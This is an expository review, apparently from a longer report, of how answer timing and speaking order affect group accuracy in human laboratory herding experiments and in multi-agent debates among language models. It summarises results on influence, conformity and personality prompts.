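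Some language models would fail this test. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), models were right about 58% of the time when they gave a confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 63% when they gave one between 0.6 and 0.7. The probabilities that a model assigns to its own words can be a better guide. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), accuracy fell steadily as uncertainty measured from these probabilities rose.

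Researchers have begun to let AI agents choose when to speak. Instead of giving whole speeches in turn, agents in *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate* (Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues, 2026) present their arguments sentence by sentence, and the most urgent one speaks next. But models can interrupt before they have enough information. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) tested this with a guessing game in which one model describes something and another tries to identify it. Pairs succeeded 74% of the time when the listener couldn't interrupt. When the listener was prompted to decide for itself, it often interrupted too early, and success fell to 50%. Training the listener to pick better moments brought success back to 74%, with about three-quarters of the original amount of communication.

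Panel members' poor self-knowledge also makes their confidence scores less accurate, but an organiser can correct the scores. ReConcile, a method described in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), adjusts each language model's stated confidence before using it to weight the model's vote. Under free timing, an organiser cannot make this correction in time, because other panel members have already acted on the early vote.

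An organiser shouldn't rely on natural reaction times either, because people tend to be only slightly surer of their quick decisions. In *Are you sure?* (2024), a study of drivers deciding whether to turn left across traffic, the correlation between response time and confidence was −0.27. Two explicit rounds, with a stated standard for voting in the first, would be clearer than letting members answer whenever they feel ready.

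Finally, everyone must interpret silence the same way. Suppose one of the three reviewers comes from an institution where juniors speak first. She votes early when her evidence is weak, and when it is strong she waits and then votes her own signal. Her colleagues follow the original plan and assume she does too. The panel is then right 83.3% of the time, slightly less than if all three had voted at the same time.

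Silence is even harder to interpret when participants have private stakes. *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (Yaish, Abramova and Böhme, 2024) models voters who each want a particular side to win and know that undecided voters will back whoever is ahead. These partisans may all vote early to sway the undecided or all wait until the last minute, depending on the cost of voting and on when undecided voters cast their ballots. Their timing therefore doesn't show how good their evidence is.

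## What did people do in experiments when they could wait?

In models where members choose when to answer, those with strong evidence often answer early and the others learn from them. Laboratory experiments show how far real people behave this way. Most of these experiments pay each participant for her own success and deduct something for every round she waits, so they resemble a panel whose members have their own stakes.

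### Nine people and two urns

In *The Right Choice at the Right Time*, Sgroi (2000) asked 54 people, in groups of nine, to guess which of two urns he had picked at random. One urn held two red balls and one white, and the other held two white and one red. Each person privately drew two balls, putting the first back before drawing the second. Two balls of the same colour point to the right urn 80% of the time, while one of each colour gives no information about which urn it is.

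A clock then started. Each minute, participants wrote down "red", "white" or "wait", and at the end of the minute the experimenter posted any colour choices on a board. A correct guess earned £3.50 in the first minute and 25p less for each minute after that. A wrong guess earned nothing beyond a fixed fee of £1.50 a game. Each group played four games, for a total of 216 decisions.

Sgroi proposes a plan in which people with a strong signal answer in the first minute, while everyone else waits a minute and then follows the majority. To check that nobody would gain by departing from it, he compares the cost of waiting with the value of seeing the others' first answers. A person with two red balls is 80% sure of red, so waiting a minute costs her 20p on average (0.8 × 25p). He calculates that she gains 0.5p from seeing the other answers, so she should answer at once. A person with one ball of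 each colour loses 12.5p on average by waiting (0.5 × 25p) but gains 38.5p by his calculation, so she should wait.

The figure of 0.5p is much too low. Its formula weights the other eight people's draws as if the red urn were certain to be the right one, but someone with two red balls should give the white urn a one-in-five chance. If the white urn is right, the others' first answers will outweigh her own signal about three times in four. Waiting would raise her accuracy from 80% to 93.5%, which is worth 44p, more than twice what the delay costs her. The same correction raises the neutral person's gain to £1.34, so she should certainly wait. If everyone else follows the plan, a person with a strong signal does better by breaking it and waiting. This is the free-riding problem that Chamley and Gale described for investors.

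Participants still mostly kept to the plan. In the paper's appendix, which lists every draw and answer, people with a strong signal answered in the first minute in 109 of 127 cases, and people with a neutral signal waited in all 89 cases. Nearly every game ended within two or three minutes, although the rules allowed 15.

Watching the others helped participants guess the right urn. They were right 168 times out of 216, or 78%. If they had all answered alone, with the neutral ones tossing a coin, they would have been right about 65% of the time on the same draws. If they had followed the plan perfectly, they would have been right about 83% of the time.

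### How whole groups went wrong

In two of the 24 games, most of the group picked the wrong urn. Sgroi later ran two more groups of nine under slightly different rules, and each also had one such game. The lists of draws show that all four games went wrong in the same way.

| Game | Strong signals for the right urn | Strong signals for the wrong urn | Right signals held back in the first minute | Final answers correct |
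|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, game 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 of 9 |
| Day 3, game 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 9 |
| Day 7, game 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 of 9 |
| Day 8, game 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 of 9 |

Each time, the group's combined evidence favoured the right urn, but one or two people who held some of it waited. The board then showed a tie or a lead for the wrong urn, and most of the people with neutral signals chose the wrong colour.

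All seven people who had held back then chose the wrong urn. Six of them had seen two first-minute answers against their signal and one for it, so the evidence was balanced once they included their own signal. The seventh had seen a tie, so her own signal should have decided her choice. Most of them had also watched several colleagues choose the wrong colour in the second minute, but those colleagues were copying or guessing, so their answers added no evidence. The seven seem to have treated those answers as new evidence anyway, though this is a small sample.

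Holding back usually did less damage than this. In the first six groups, people with strong signals waited 18 times, and only three of those delays came in games that went wrong. In three other games, a delay left the board tied, so the ten people with neutral signals had no majority to follow, and three of them chose the wrong urn. The other 12 delays misled nobody, because the board still showed a lead for the right urn.

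The two extra groups learned the right answer after every game, whereas the others heard all four answers at the end. This should make no difference to the best way of playing. But after a game in which most of them had been wrong, these groups slowed down:

| Average delay beyond the plan, in minutes per person | Before the bad game | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, no feedback | 0.11 | 0.06 |
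| Day 3, no feedback | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Day 7, feedback | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Day 8, feedback | 0.06 | 0.39 |

Sgroi suggests that people exaggerated the risk of another wrong majority because they had just seen one. The published version (Sgroi 2003) concludes that feedback made matters worse. Feedback did make people slower, but in each of the three games played after the bad ones, eight of the nine participants still chose the right urn, so the extra delay cost them only pennies. On day 8, the delay had also shrunk by the second game. Slowing down is still a danger if it affects people with strong signals, as it may, because their waiting misled the groups in the first place.

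### Free timing and a fixed order with the same urns

The urn experiment had no groups that spoke in a fixed order, but we can calculate the accuracy of each rule for a panel of nine people who each draw two balls. We assume that anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin, and that everyone interprets earlier answers correctly. The panel's verdict is the one a listener would favour after weighing all nine answers.

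| Rule | Members' own answers correct | Panel's verdict correct |
|---|---|---|
| All answer at once | 66.7% | 85.5% |
| Fixed order | 79.1% | 83.4% |
| Free timing, strong signals first | 85.0% | 92.5% |

As in the earlier three-member example, free timing does best because it shows how strong each member's evidence is. In a fixed order, a neutral member's guess looks the same as a colleague's strong signal. No rule could do better than 92.5% with these draws. Sealed answers would again reach 92.5%, without delay, if members honestly marked how strong their evidence was.

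The real groups came close to this. A majority chose the right urn in 22 of the first 24 games, or 92%, though 24 games are too few to rule out a true rate of 83%. The result also depended on people with strong signals answering promptly, even though each could have earned more by waiting.

### Who went first

*Strategic Delay and Rational Imitation in the Laboratory* (Ziegelmeyer, Boun My and colleagues, 2005) also found that better-informed people decided earlier. According to *Behavioral Biases in Endogenous-Timing Herding Games* (Ivanov, Levin and Peck, 2012), two people in the experiment each received a whole number between −4 and 4, and both had to guess whether the sum was positive or negative. Numbers farther from zero were therefore stronger evidence. In equilibrium, people holding 4 or −4 guess in the first round, those holding 3 or −3 in the second, and so on.

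More often, participants guessed in the first round with either a 3 or a 4. This saves time and adds few mistakes. A partner with a 2 or less can still safely copy whoever went first, because either number outweighs hers. The person with a 3 makes a mistake only if her partner holds a 4 with the opposite sign. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues interpret such departures from equilibrium as participants trying to consider how much an early answer helps the other person.

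Ivanov and colleagues suggest instead that people don't notice when waiting would pay. In their experiment, 270 students could invest in a project that was equally likely to return 10 or nothing. Investing cost 3.5 or 6.5, and each student had a signal about the return that was right 70% of the time. Each round of waiting reduced any profit or loss by 10%. Some students played in pairs and others in groups of ten.

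A student in a group of ten can learn much more by waiting than one in a pair, so she should be less willing to go first. But group size hardly changed the students' behaviour. The table shows how often those with a favourable signal invested in the first round, when everyone faced the same cost.

| Cost of investing | Pairs, equilibrium | Pairs, actual | Groups of ten, equilibrium | Groups of ten, actual |
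|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 100% | 78% | 75% | 79% |
| 6.5 | 49% | 38% | 7% | 39% |

Students also failed to take advantage of colleagues' lower costs. In some games the cost varied from person to person, so a student with the high cost could have let a colleague with the low cost go first, but she invested in the first round about as often as when everyone faced the high cost.

A wish to help others could explain some of this, because an early investment informs nine people in a large group and only one in a pair. That would push students to invest sooner in large groups while self-interest pushed them to wait, and the two might cancel out. But they would have to do so almost exactly, and in the varied-cost games as well, so inattention seems the simpler explanation. Either way, people free-ride less than the theory predicts, so the group learns more from its early movers.

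Students in stronger positions were more likely to invest early. Across all the games, those with a favourable signal invested in the first round 68–79% of the time when their cost was low and 35–39% when it was high. With an unfavourable signal, the figures were 11–17% at the low cost and 5–7% at the high cost. An early move is still imperfect evidence of a strong position, since some people with bad news invested at once and some with excellent news waited. In the pairs, students with a favourable signal and a low cost had nothing to gain by waiting, whatever their partner did, yet more than a fifth of them waited.

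People can delay because they are cautious, not only because their evidence is weak. Çelen and Hyndman (2012), in *An experiment of social learning with endogenous timing*, let pairs of participants choose between a safe option and a risky one over three stages. A participant could switch from the safe option to the risky one, but not back. People delayed most when their private information gave little support to the risky option, as the theory predicts. Risk aversion also affected when they moved, and it often led to outcomes that were inefficient in hindsight. A reviewer who is slow to raise an objection she can't withdraw may likewise have good evidence but be averse to risk.

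The ordering also appears in a simulated financial market. Park and Sgroi (2012), in *Herding, Contrarianism and Delay in Financial Market Trading*, collected about 2,000 trades in six versions of an experiment where the price moved with each purchase or sale. Traders with clearly good or bad news traded first. Those whose information suggested a middling outcome came next, and those whose information suggested an extreme outcome, but not which extreme, waited longest. In theory, this last group is the one liable to follow the crowd, buying after a price rise when they would have sold at the start. Such switching was more common than in comparable experiments where traders couldn't choose when to trade.

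Many of these trades also came in bursts, but Park and Sgroi found no evidence that private information or crowd-following caused the bursts. Members answering at nearly the same time therefore does not by itself show that they copied one another.

The pattern does not hold when people are rewarded for going first. In *Rational and Heuristic Driven Trading Panics in an Experimental Asset Market* (2016), traders could wait for better information about an asset, but each also wanted to trade before the others moved the price. Many traded at once and gave up the better information. Some of these panics were rational under the rules of the market, but others were not and came from a rule of thumb that about 40% of traders relied on and did not unlearn with experience. A panel that gives credit to whoever spots a problem first could create the same rush.

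### How people read early answers and silence

People tend to give others' choices too little weight when those choices conflict with their own evidence. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites Weizsäcker's meta-study of experiments with a fixed speaking order, in which participants followed their own evidence more often than was best for them. It also cites later work that found people gave their own evidence too much weight only when it conflicted with what others had done.

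People showed the same caution when they could choose when to act. In the pairs studied by Ivanov and colleagues, some students with an unfavourable signal and a cost of 3.5 saw their partner invest at once. Given how often participants actually invested with good and bad signals, the partner's investment raised the chance of a good project from 30% to about 44%, above the 35% needed to justify investing. Only 51% of these students invested.

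Students were sometimes more cautious in groups of ten. When everyone faced the high cost, a student with a favourable signal who had waited should have invested once two others had. These students reached a 50% chance of investing only once five or six others had invested. Students also treated an investment as equally good news whether or not everyone faced the same cost, even though someone with a low cost needs less evidence to invest.

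Silence was also hard to interpret because its meaning depends on how colleagues actually behave. Suppose a student has a favourable signal and a cost of 6.5, so she needs a 65% chance of a good project. If her partner doesn't invest in the first round, equilibrium reasoning lowers that chance from 70% to 64%, and she should stay out. But real partners with good signals held back more often than in equilibrium, so their silence was weaker evidence of a bad signal, and the chance fell only to 66%. Investing was therefore just worthwhile, contrary to the equilibrium reasoning, and 26% of students in this position invested.

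People can be too cautious and still count the same evidence twice, as the seven urn players seem to have done. *Social Learning in a Human Society* (2014) found a related problem among undergraduates at the University of British Columbia who could see one another's answers while judging a task. In many trials, a student's opinion could pass to another student and back, and the first student might then mistake it for new support. Students who kept their first judgment decided faster, on average, than those who learned from others.

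### Hesitation as evidence

Even a panel that speaks in a fixed order can learn from timing, because members take longer over some answers than others. *Using Response Times to Infer Others' Private Information* (Frydman and Krajbich, 2022) tested this with 72 students. Groups of eight took turns, in random order, guessing which of two equally likely states was true. Each student had a signal that was right two-thirds of the time and saw all earlier guesses. Every turn lasted ten seconds, however quickly the student chose. In half the rounds, the screen also showed how long each earlier student had taken.

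People hesitated when their signal disagreed with the majority. Students who went along with the majority took 1.9 seconds on average when their signal agreed with it and 3.9 seconds when it didn't. Both groups made the same guesses, so only their response times showed that some students were suppressing contrary evidence. The difference remained when all earlier students had made the same guess, except in the longest such runs.

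Later students understood this without instruction. The figures below show how often students in the last five positions stuck to their own signal when it disagreed with the guess just before theirs.

| | Previous student was fast | Previous student was slow |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 33.1% | 65.5% |
| Times hidden | 38.0% | 42.7% |

Students in this experiment were right to discount hesitant answers. Slower answers were less often correct, and slower students were no more accurate than quicker ones, as they might have been if taking longer meant taking more care.

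Seeing response times helped mainly when the first two students both had wrong signals. In those rounds, later students whose evidence contradicted the previous guess earned $0.30 per decision if they could see response times and $0.11 if they couldn't (p = 0.008), out of a possible $1. Two wrong signals in a row occur only one time in nine. Over all rounds, the corresponding figures were $0.58 and $0.56, a difference compatible with chance. Frydman and Krajbich calculate that even seeing every earlier signal would have raised earnings only from about $0.64 to $0.68 if everyone had reasoned perfectly.

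Students had no reason to disguise their hesitation, because their pay didn't depend on what later students did. Their response times were much the same whether or not others could see them. Panel members who care about the verdict or about looking confident might learn to answer at a steady pace, which would hide their hesitation. In a review that takes days, a slow answer may also just mean that the reviewer was busy.

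### What error and delay cost

In the urn experiment, mistakes cost participants much more than extra waiting. Those in the first six groups earned £16.44 on average, compared with the £17.20 they could have expected if everyone had followed the plan. Since £6 of each amount was a fixed fee, they lost about 7% of the prize money they could have expected. Judging from the draws and answers, late answers account for about 10p of the 76p difference and wrong answers for the rest. But delay caused some of those wrong answers, which came in games where people with the right evidence had held back.

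The investment experiment shows that a group can reveal useful information without its members using it well. Ivanov and colleagues calculated how much a player could have gained by watching the others and responding in the best possible way. In groups of ten where everyone faced the high cost, that player could have gained 0.34 per game, compared with 0.045 if the others had played the equilibrium. Self-interested players would almost all have waited in this game, whereas the real students revealed far more by going ahead. Average profits still did not exceed the equilibrium level, because too few students acted on what they saw.

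In the other games, the group revealed about as much information as in equilibrium, or less. For example, with ten students and a low cost for everyone, the shrewd player's gain was 0.46, compared with 0.63 in equilibrium. Some students with favourable signals waited when they should have invested, and some with unfavourable signals invested, which made each investment less informative.

In *Social and Private Learning with Endogenous Decision Timing*, Jamison, Owens and Woroch had participants decide when to give up an existing technology for a safe new one or a risky new one, with a little more information about the risky one each round. People deciding alone, with nobody to learn from, waited longer than was best for them. Seeing other participants' choices made them slightly faster and raised their profits, even though those choices did not affect their own payoffs. So when panel members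 can choose when to speak, their delay may not all be strategic, and seeing a colleague commit may shorten it.

Letting participants choose when to act raised welfare in an experiment where they gained from acting together. Brindisi and colleagues (2011), in *The Effect of Endogenous Timing on Coordination Under Asymmetric Information*, studied pairs in which each person had private information about the state of the economy and could decide when to invest. The more optimistic partner has good reason to invest immediately, and this can persuade a partner who would otherwise have done nothing. The early investment reveals that the first investor's information is favorable, and it removes the second investor's fear of investing alone.

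Participants earned significantly more when they could choose when to decide than when both had to decide simultaneously. The information in an early move influenced them more than the reassurance it gave. Unlike the urn players, these pairs had a reason to go first, because investing early could bring in the partner whose support made the investment profitable. The experiment compared free timing with simultaneous decisions, so it doesn't show whether free timing would also have beaten an order set in advance.

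## Which language model has most influence when models speak in turn?

Developers often have several language models discuss a question before settling on an answer, a method known as *multi-agent debate*. In a *round-robin* debate, models speak one at a time in a fixed order, and each reads what the others have said so far. After the last model has spoken, the first starts a new round and can respond to the others. If three models debate for four rounds, they make twelve statements, and only the first is written without seeing another model's statement.

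In a *simultaneous* debate, every model first submits a sealed report, answering without seeing the others' answers. In each later round, it reads the others' answers from the previous round and updates its own without seeing their new ones. A model can't choose to wait in either format, so the others can't infer the strength of its evidence from when it answers.

### One strong model and two weak ones

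In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao measured how speaking order changes a model's *influence*, meaning how often its initial answer becomes the team's answer when members disagree at first. Each team had one strong model and two copies of a weaker one. The strong model spoke either first or last in each of four rounds, and a majority of the final answers decided the team's answer. The researchers formed ten pairings from seven models and gave every team the same 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems).

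The researchers also had each model answer every question alone to get its initial answer. They calculated influence from the questions where the strong and weak models' initial answers differed and the team's final answer matched one of them. These made up about 45% of all questions.

The strong model's answer prevailed in 79.8% of these cases when the model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. It had more influence speaking first in all 40 combinations of pairing and benchmark. Teams were also more accurate when it spoke first, at 68.8% against 66.4%, though accuracy was higher in only 30 of the 40 combinations and lower in eight.

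Speaking order shifted influence by 21 points on 45% of the questions, so it decided whose answer won on about 9% of all questions. Accuracy rose by only 2.3 points because on many of those questions both models were wrong, or the weak one was right.

All ten pairings used one of two Google models as the strong member. Averaging the paper's detailed results for each of them gives a more mixed picture:

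| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence when speaking first | 72.9% | 86.8% | 79.8% |
| Influence when speaking last | 48.2% | 69.5% | 58.8% |
| Team accuracy, strong model first | 63.5% | 74.1% | 68.8% |
| Team accuracy, strong model last | 61.6% | 71.2% | 66.4% |
| Accuracy of the strong model alone | 52.6% | 72.0% | 62.3% |

On average, teams beat their strong member working alone, whether it speaks first or last. Nearly all of that gain comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did 9 to 11 points better with teammates that were right only 41% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash gained only two points from its team when it spoke first, and when it spoke last the team did slightly worse than Gemini 3 Flash alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that the weak models contribute useful information. Another possible reason is that a model in a debate gets four chances to reconsider,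 while a model working alone gives one brief answer. The study has no control in which the strong model revises its own answer four times.

One question shows how a late speaker loses influence. The models must say what determines the standard size of a key, the small piece of metal that locks a wheel to its shaft. Alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly chooses the shaft's diameter, while the weaker model chooses the key's thickness. In the debate, two copies of the weaker model speak first and both choose thickness. Gemini 2.5 Flash then chooses thickness too, without mentioning the shaft's diameter, and all three keep that answer to the end.

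The strong model lost less influence by speaking last when it was much more accurate than its partners. Each ten-point increase in the accuracy gap reduced the loss by about four points. The loss also varied by subject. On SuperGPQA, the strong model's influence was 81.1% when it spoke first and 45.2% when it spoke last. On the algebra problems, the figures were 81.4% and 73.3%, perhaps because a model can check algebra by working through it again.

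### Why it helps to open with the strongest model

Ottaviani and Sørensen's warning against letting the best member speak first applies to a panel whose decision maker weighs each statement by the speaker's expertise. These teams instead decide by majority vote, and the weak models hold two of the three votes, so a strong model can win a disagreement only by persuading at least one of them.

It has a poor chance of doing so once they agree with each other. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, had teams of models solve logic puzzles, and tracked what happened when a model started out as part of a wrong majority. Gemini 2.5 Flash went on to correct itself in 34.4% of these cases, while its weaker sibling Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in as few as 3.6%. (The paper also concludes that "debate order" matters little, but this refers to the order in which the models discussed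 the characters in the puzzle.)

These findings fit Alpern and Chen's results on majority voting, which favour hearing stronger jurors early. However, Alpern and Chen found that the most able of three jurors should go second, an order Xu and colleagues did not test. Without results for that order, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the advantage of going first and how much from the disadvantage of first hearing two colleagues agree. In 39.1% of the debate systems classified in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a designated judge, not a vote, decides the outcome, and a judge who knows which model is best could give that model's answer more weight.

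The two weak members are also copies of one model, running at a setting that makes its output nearly the same every time. The second copy's agreement with the first therefore adds almost no evidence, though it looks like a second opinion. The strong model's prompt doesn't mention that the other two are copies or that they are weaker, whereas in the theory each member knows how good the others are.

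This ignorance alone can make a strong model give up its answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a strong model that is right 90% of the time disagrees with two weak models that are each right 70% of the time. Even if the weak models answered independently, their combined strength in log-odds would be 1.69, less than the strong model's 2.20, so the strong model should keep its answer. But if it assumes the weak models are as accurate as itself, their combined strength appears to be 4.39, and it should switch.

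Two other features of these debates make it less harmful for the strong model to speak first. The models give a short justification with each answer, and Alpern and Chen proved that the most able juror should go first when jurors reveal their evidence along with their votes. The models also speak four times, so a weak model that copies the first speaker in the first round can change its answer later. When the strong model spoke first, the weak models' answer prevailed in 20% of disagreements. The experiment didn't vary any of these features, so it can't show which matters most.

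Results may differ for larger teams, teams of three different models, or open-ended tasks, where an answer can be partly right and a late speaker can improve it without rejecting it. The models tested are also well behind the best ones available at the end of 2026. Gemini 3 Flash lost 17 points of influence by speaking last and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25, so newer models may be less sensitive to speaking order, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

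### Making a late speaker less agreeable

Xu and colleagues then tried to offset the strong model's disadvantage when speaking last by prompting some of the models to adopt personality traits. They used two traits from the Big Five, a standard way of describing personality in psychology. One was agreeableness, the tendency to accommodate other people. The "low agreeableness" prompt told a model to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to resist changing its answer without strong counter-evidence. The "high agreeableness" prompt told it to accommodate the others and move towards compromise.

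| Prompt, with the strong model speaking last | Change in the strong model's influence (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model less agreeable | +9.6 | +1.6 |
| Strong model more agreeable | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| Weak models less agreeable | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Weak models more agreeable | +3.8 | 0.0 |
| Strong model less agreeable, weak models more | +12.6 | +0.8 |

Making the strong model less agreeable recovered nearly half the influence it had lost by speaking last and about 70% of the lost accuracy. In the debate about the key, the strong model now kept its answer and argued that the shaft's diameter determines the key's thickness. Both weak copies switched to the right answer in the next round.

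The combination in the last row gave the strong model the most influence, but the team was less accurate than when the weak models had no personality prompt. Weak models that accommodate everyone presumably stop defending even their correct answers.

The other trait was extraversion. High-extraversion prompts generally made models write longer justifications, but in all four tests the side given an extraversion prompt lost three or four points of influence, whether the prompt told it to be assertive or reserved. Perhaps any assigned personality makes a model slightly easier to sway. A prompt that set every trait to neutral would test this, but the study did not include one.

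The remedy's effect may also depend on the prompt's wording. For GPT-4o mini paired with Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers tried a simpler prompt that named the trait but gave no instructions on how to behave. With low agreeableness, the strong model's influence was 82.7%, compared with about 80.4% without any personality prompt, and accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 74.4%. The full prompt may therefore work mainly because it includes instructions for the model to hold its ground.

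This remedy requires the organiser to know which model is strongest, because telling the weak models to resist makes the team worse. An organiser who knows this can instead let that model speak first, which gave slightly higher accuracy (68.8% against 68.1%). The prompt is more useful when the strongest model has to speak last, for example because its job is to review what cheaper models have written.

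### When speaking first matters less

Early speakers can also lose their advantage over a longer debate. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues had three copies of the model Llama 3.2 play a Republican, a Democrat and a politically neutral American. The three made opening statements, debated for ten rounds and gave closing statements. Another model rated each statement on a seven-point scale of agreement with a political proposition.

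The researchers tried all six speaking orders. Order had a statistically significant effect on average attitudes in the debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence. In the opening statements and first rounds, all three characters leaned further right if the Republican spoke first and further left if the Democrat did. By the closing statements, their attitudes were about the same whether the first speaker was partisan or neutral.

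This doesn't necessarily mean that long debates correct the first speaker's influence. In these debates the Republican generally drifted towards the other two, which Bandaru and colleagues suggest may reflect a bias in the models' training. Such a bias would bring the characters to similar positions wherever they started. The partisans were also told to keep trying to influence the neutral character, so an opposing view was always present. The teams in *When Order Matters* had no such instructions, and once all three models gave the same answer, none was left to argue for another. In a pilot test on 50 questions, agreement and accuracy had largely stopped rising by the fourth round, so more rounds would probably not have removed the effect of speaking order.

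Openers also had an advantage when two models with opposite assigned positions tried to persuade each other. In the simulated debates in *Beyond Inefficiency* (Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold, 2026), the model that spoke first won 68–69% of the time between copies of Llama 3.1, 66% with GPT-OSS and 58–62% with a small Mistral model. A little of this advantage probably arises because the second speaker has the first opportunity to concede. If every reply had the same one-in-eight chance of being a concession, the opener would win 53% of the time, which is still below the observed figures. The topics were controversial and had no agreed answer, so the study can't show whether openers also win when they are wrong.

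In negotiations, going later can be an advantage. In *AI Tour Meeting*, Kikuta (2026) had three models with different tastes plan a day trip and rotated them through the speaking positions. When their preferences agreed, speaking position made no significant difference. When their preferences conflicted, the others accepted proposals from the second and third speakers significantly more often than those from the first. A later speaker has already learned what the others want, whereas the first speaker mostly succeeded after asking them. However, Kikuta measured how often proposals were accepted, and a model can get its proposals accepted by giving up what it wanted.

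*CalBench* (2026), a test in which models arrange meetings while protecting private information, found that the first speaker in a negotiation revealed more of it than later speakers did, scoring 4.71 against 3.78 on the benchmark's measure of excess disclosure. The first speaker's schedules were no better or worse.

Speaking early seems to give a model the most influence when the group is looking for one correct answer and later speakers can mistake agreement for evidence. In a negotiation, what early speakers reveal helps later ones make better offers.

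### A later place in the prompt

*Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that viewpoints placed later carry more weight, which appears to contradict *When Order Matters*. The models in this experiment debated simultaneously. Each answered alone, then updated its answer after receiving a prompt that listed the others' answers. The researchers changed only the order of that list.

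With ten agents and one round of debate, placing the correct answers last raised a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, from 41.2% to 64.0% accuracy on logical deduction. GPT-4o mini improved from 87.2% to 90.4% on the same task, and the stronger Qwen-Plus stayed at 94.0%. Late answers had more influence whether or not they were right. In another test, about 20 opposing answers placed after a block of 40 were enough to change the outcome about half the time.

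In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, every model forms its answer before it reads any other, so a late position in the list makes an answer more prominent to the reader but no less independent. In a round-robin debate, speaking late can change the answer itself, because the last speaker has read the earlier answers and may have abandoned its own, as in the debate about the key.

Both effects can operate in the same debate. When the strong model speaks last, its statement is the most recent one when the next round begins, which should give it extra weight. It still has less influence than when it speaks first, so it gains less from being the latest speaker than it loses by hearing the others first.

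Putting the correct answers last requires knowing which they are, so Zhang and colleagues propose putting the most widely shared answer last instead. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on logical deduction from 41.2% to 50.0%, but a simple majority vote on independent answers, without debate, scored 54.0%. The method also gives the majority answer more prominence, which is risky when models share the same mistakes.

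An organiser can vary the order of the list from reader to reader to avoid favouring anyone, but simple rotation leaves an imbalance. If three answers appear in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, each occupies every position once, yet A comes before B in two lists out of three. Using all six orders removes it. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) develops better ways to average over orders when models read or judge several items, but warns that averaging evens out a model's preferences without correcting them. For instance, a model that prefers long answers will still prefer them in every order.

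### Taking turns compared with answering together

The most direct comparison of the two formats uses questions without a correct answer. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash 1,000 everyday moral dilemmas from an internet forum. The models had four rounds to agree on one of five verdicts about who was to blame.

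In simultaneous debates between pairs of models, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict on only 3.1% of dilemmas when debating Claude and 0.6% when debating Gemini, while the other two models changed theirs on 28–41%. GPT-4.1 therefore had by far the most influence, although nothing shows that its moral judgment was better. When the models spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 and Gemini conformed most, and GPT-4.1's verdicts depended strongly on the speaking order.

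Sachdeva and van Nuenen describe this behaviour with a statistical model. Leaving out each model's general preferences and the features of the dilemma, the score for a verdict v is

score(v) = α × (1 if the model chose v in the last round, otherwise 0) + γ × (number of times others have chosen v)

A higher score makes the verdict more likely. The parameter α measures *inertia*, a model's attachment to its own previous verdict, and γ measures *conformity*, its tendency to follow other models' verdicts. The full version has separate values of γ for verdicts from earlier rounds and from the current one. In the first round of a round-robin debate, a later speaker has no previous verdict, so only conformity affects it. In a simultaneous debate, every model already has a verdict when it first reads the others', so inertia affects it too. A model with high values of both will therefore look compliant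 in a round-robin debate and stubborn in a simultaneous one, as GPT-4.1 did.

The same reasoning may explain why a strong model loses so much influence when it speaks late, since it gives its first answer after seeing two other opinions. Other results suggest that models keep an answer once they have given it. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), debaters finished with the option they had started with in 92–97% of cases. Some models change their answers far more often, however. The seven judges in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) first voted without seeing one another's verdicts, and in the next round they changed between 0.7% and 26.1% of their verdicts, depending on the judge. A model can therefore have a lot of influence just because it rarely changes its answer.

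Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, had three small models forecast the effects of economic events. In some debates, the models could read only statements made earlier in the same round, and in others only those from the previous round. The two formats did not differ significantly in how often the models referred to one another, how varied their wording was or how far their forecasts converged. But the study shuffled the speaking order in both formats, so any advantage of speaking first would have averaged out. It also didn't measure the forecasts' accuracy.

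*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) also used both formats, mainly to check that its method for keeping ideas varied worked in each. None of these three studies tests whether taking turns produces more correct verdicts than answering simultaneously, which is what an organiser choosing between the two most needs to know.

Simultaneous rounds also keep the models independent only until they read one another's answers. In 98 of 108 runs in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), models that interacted ended up with less varied opinions than the same models working alone. The paper recommends collecting judgments before the models read one another's. In a round-robin debate, each model would submit a sealed answer before the first speaker begins, so that a strong model's answer is on record even if the model later abandons it.

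## Do language models follow earlier answers too much or too little?

When a strong model speaks late and abandons its answer, it may have been too ready to agree, or it may have weighed the evidence well and been unlucky. To tell which, an experimenter needs to know how strong the evidence behind each answer was. Under Bayes' rule, a model should add the strength of the other models' evidence to that of its own, and give no weight to an answer that merely repeats earlier ones. By this standard, models often give earlier answers too little weight. But when they have hardly any evidence of their own, they can follow one another more than people do.

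### Traders who trust their own signal

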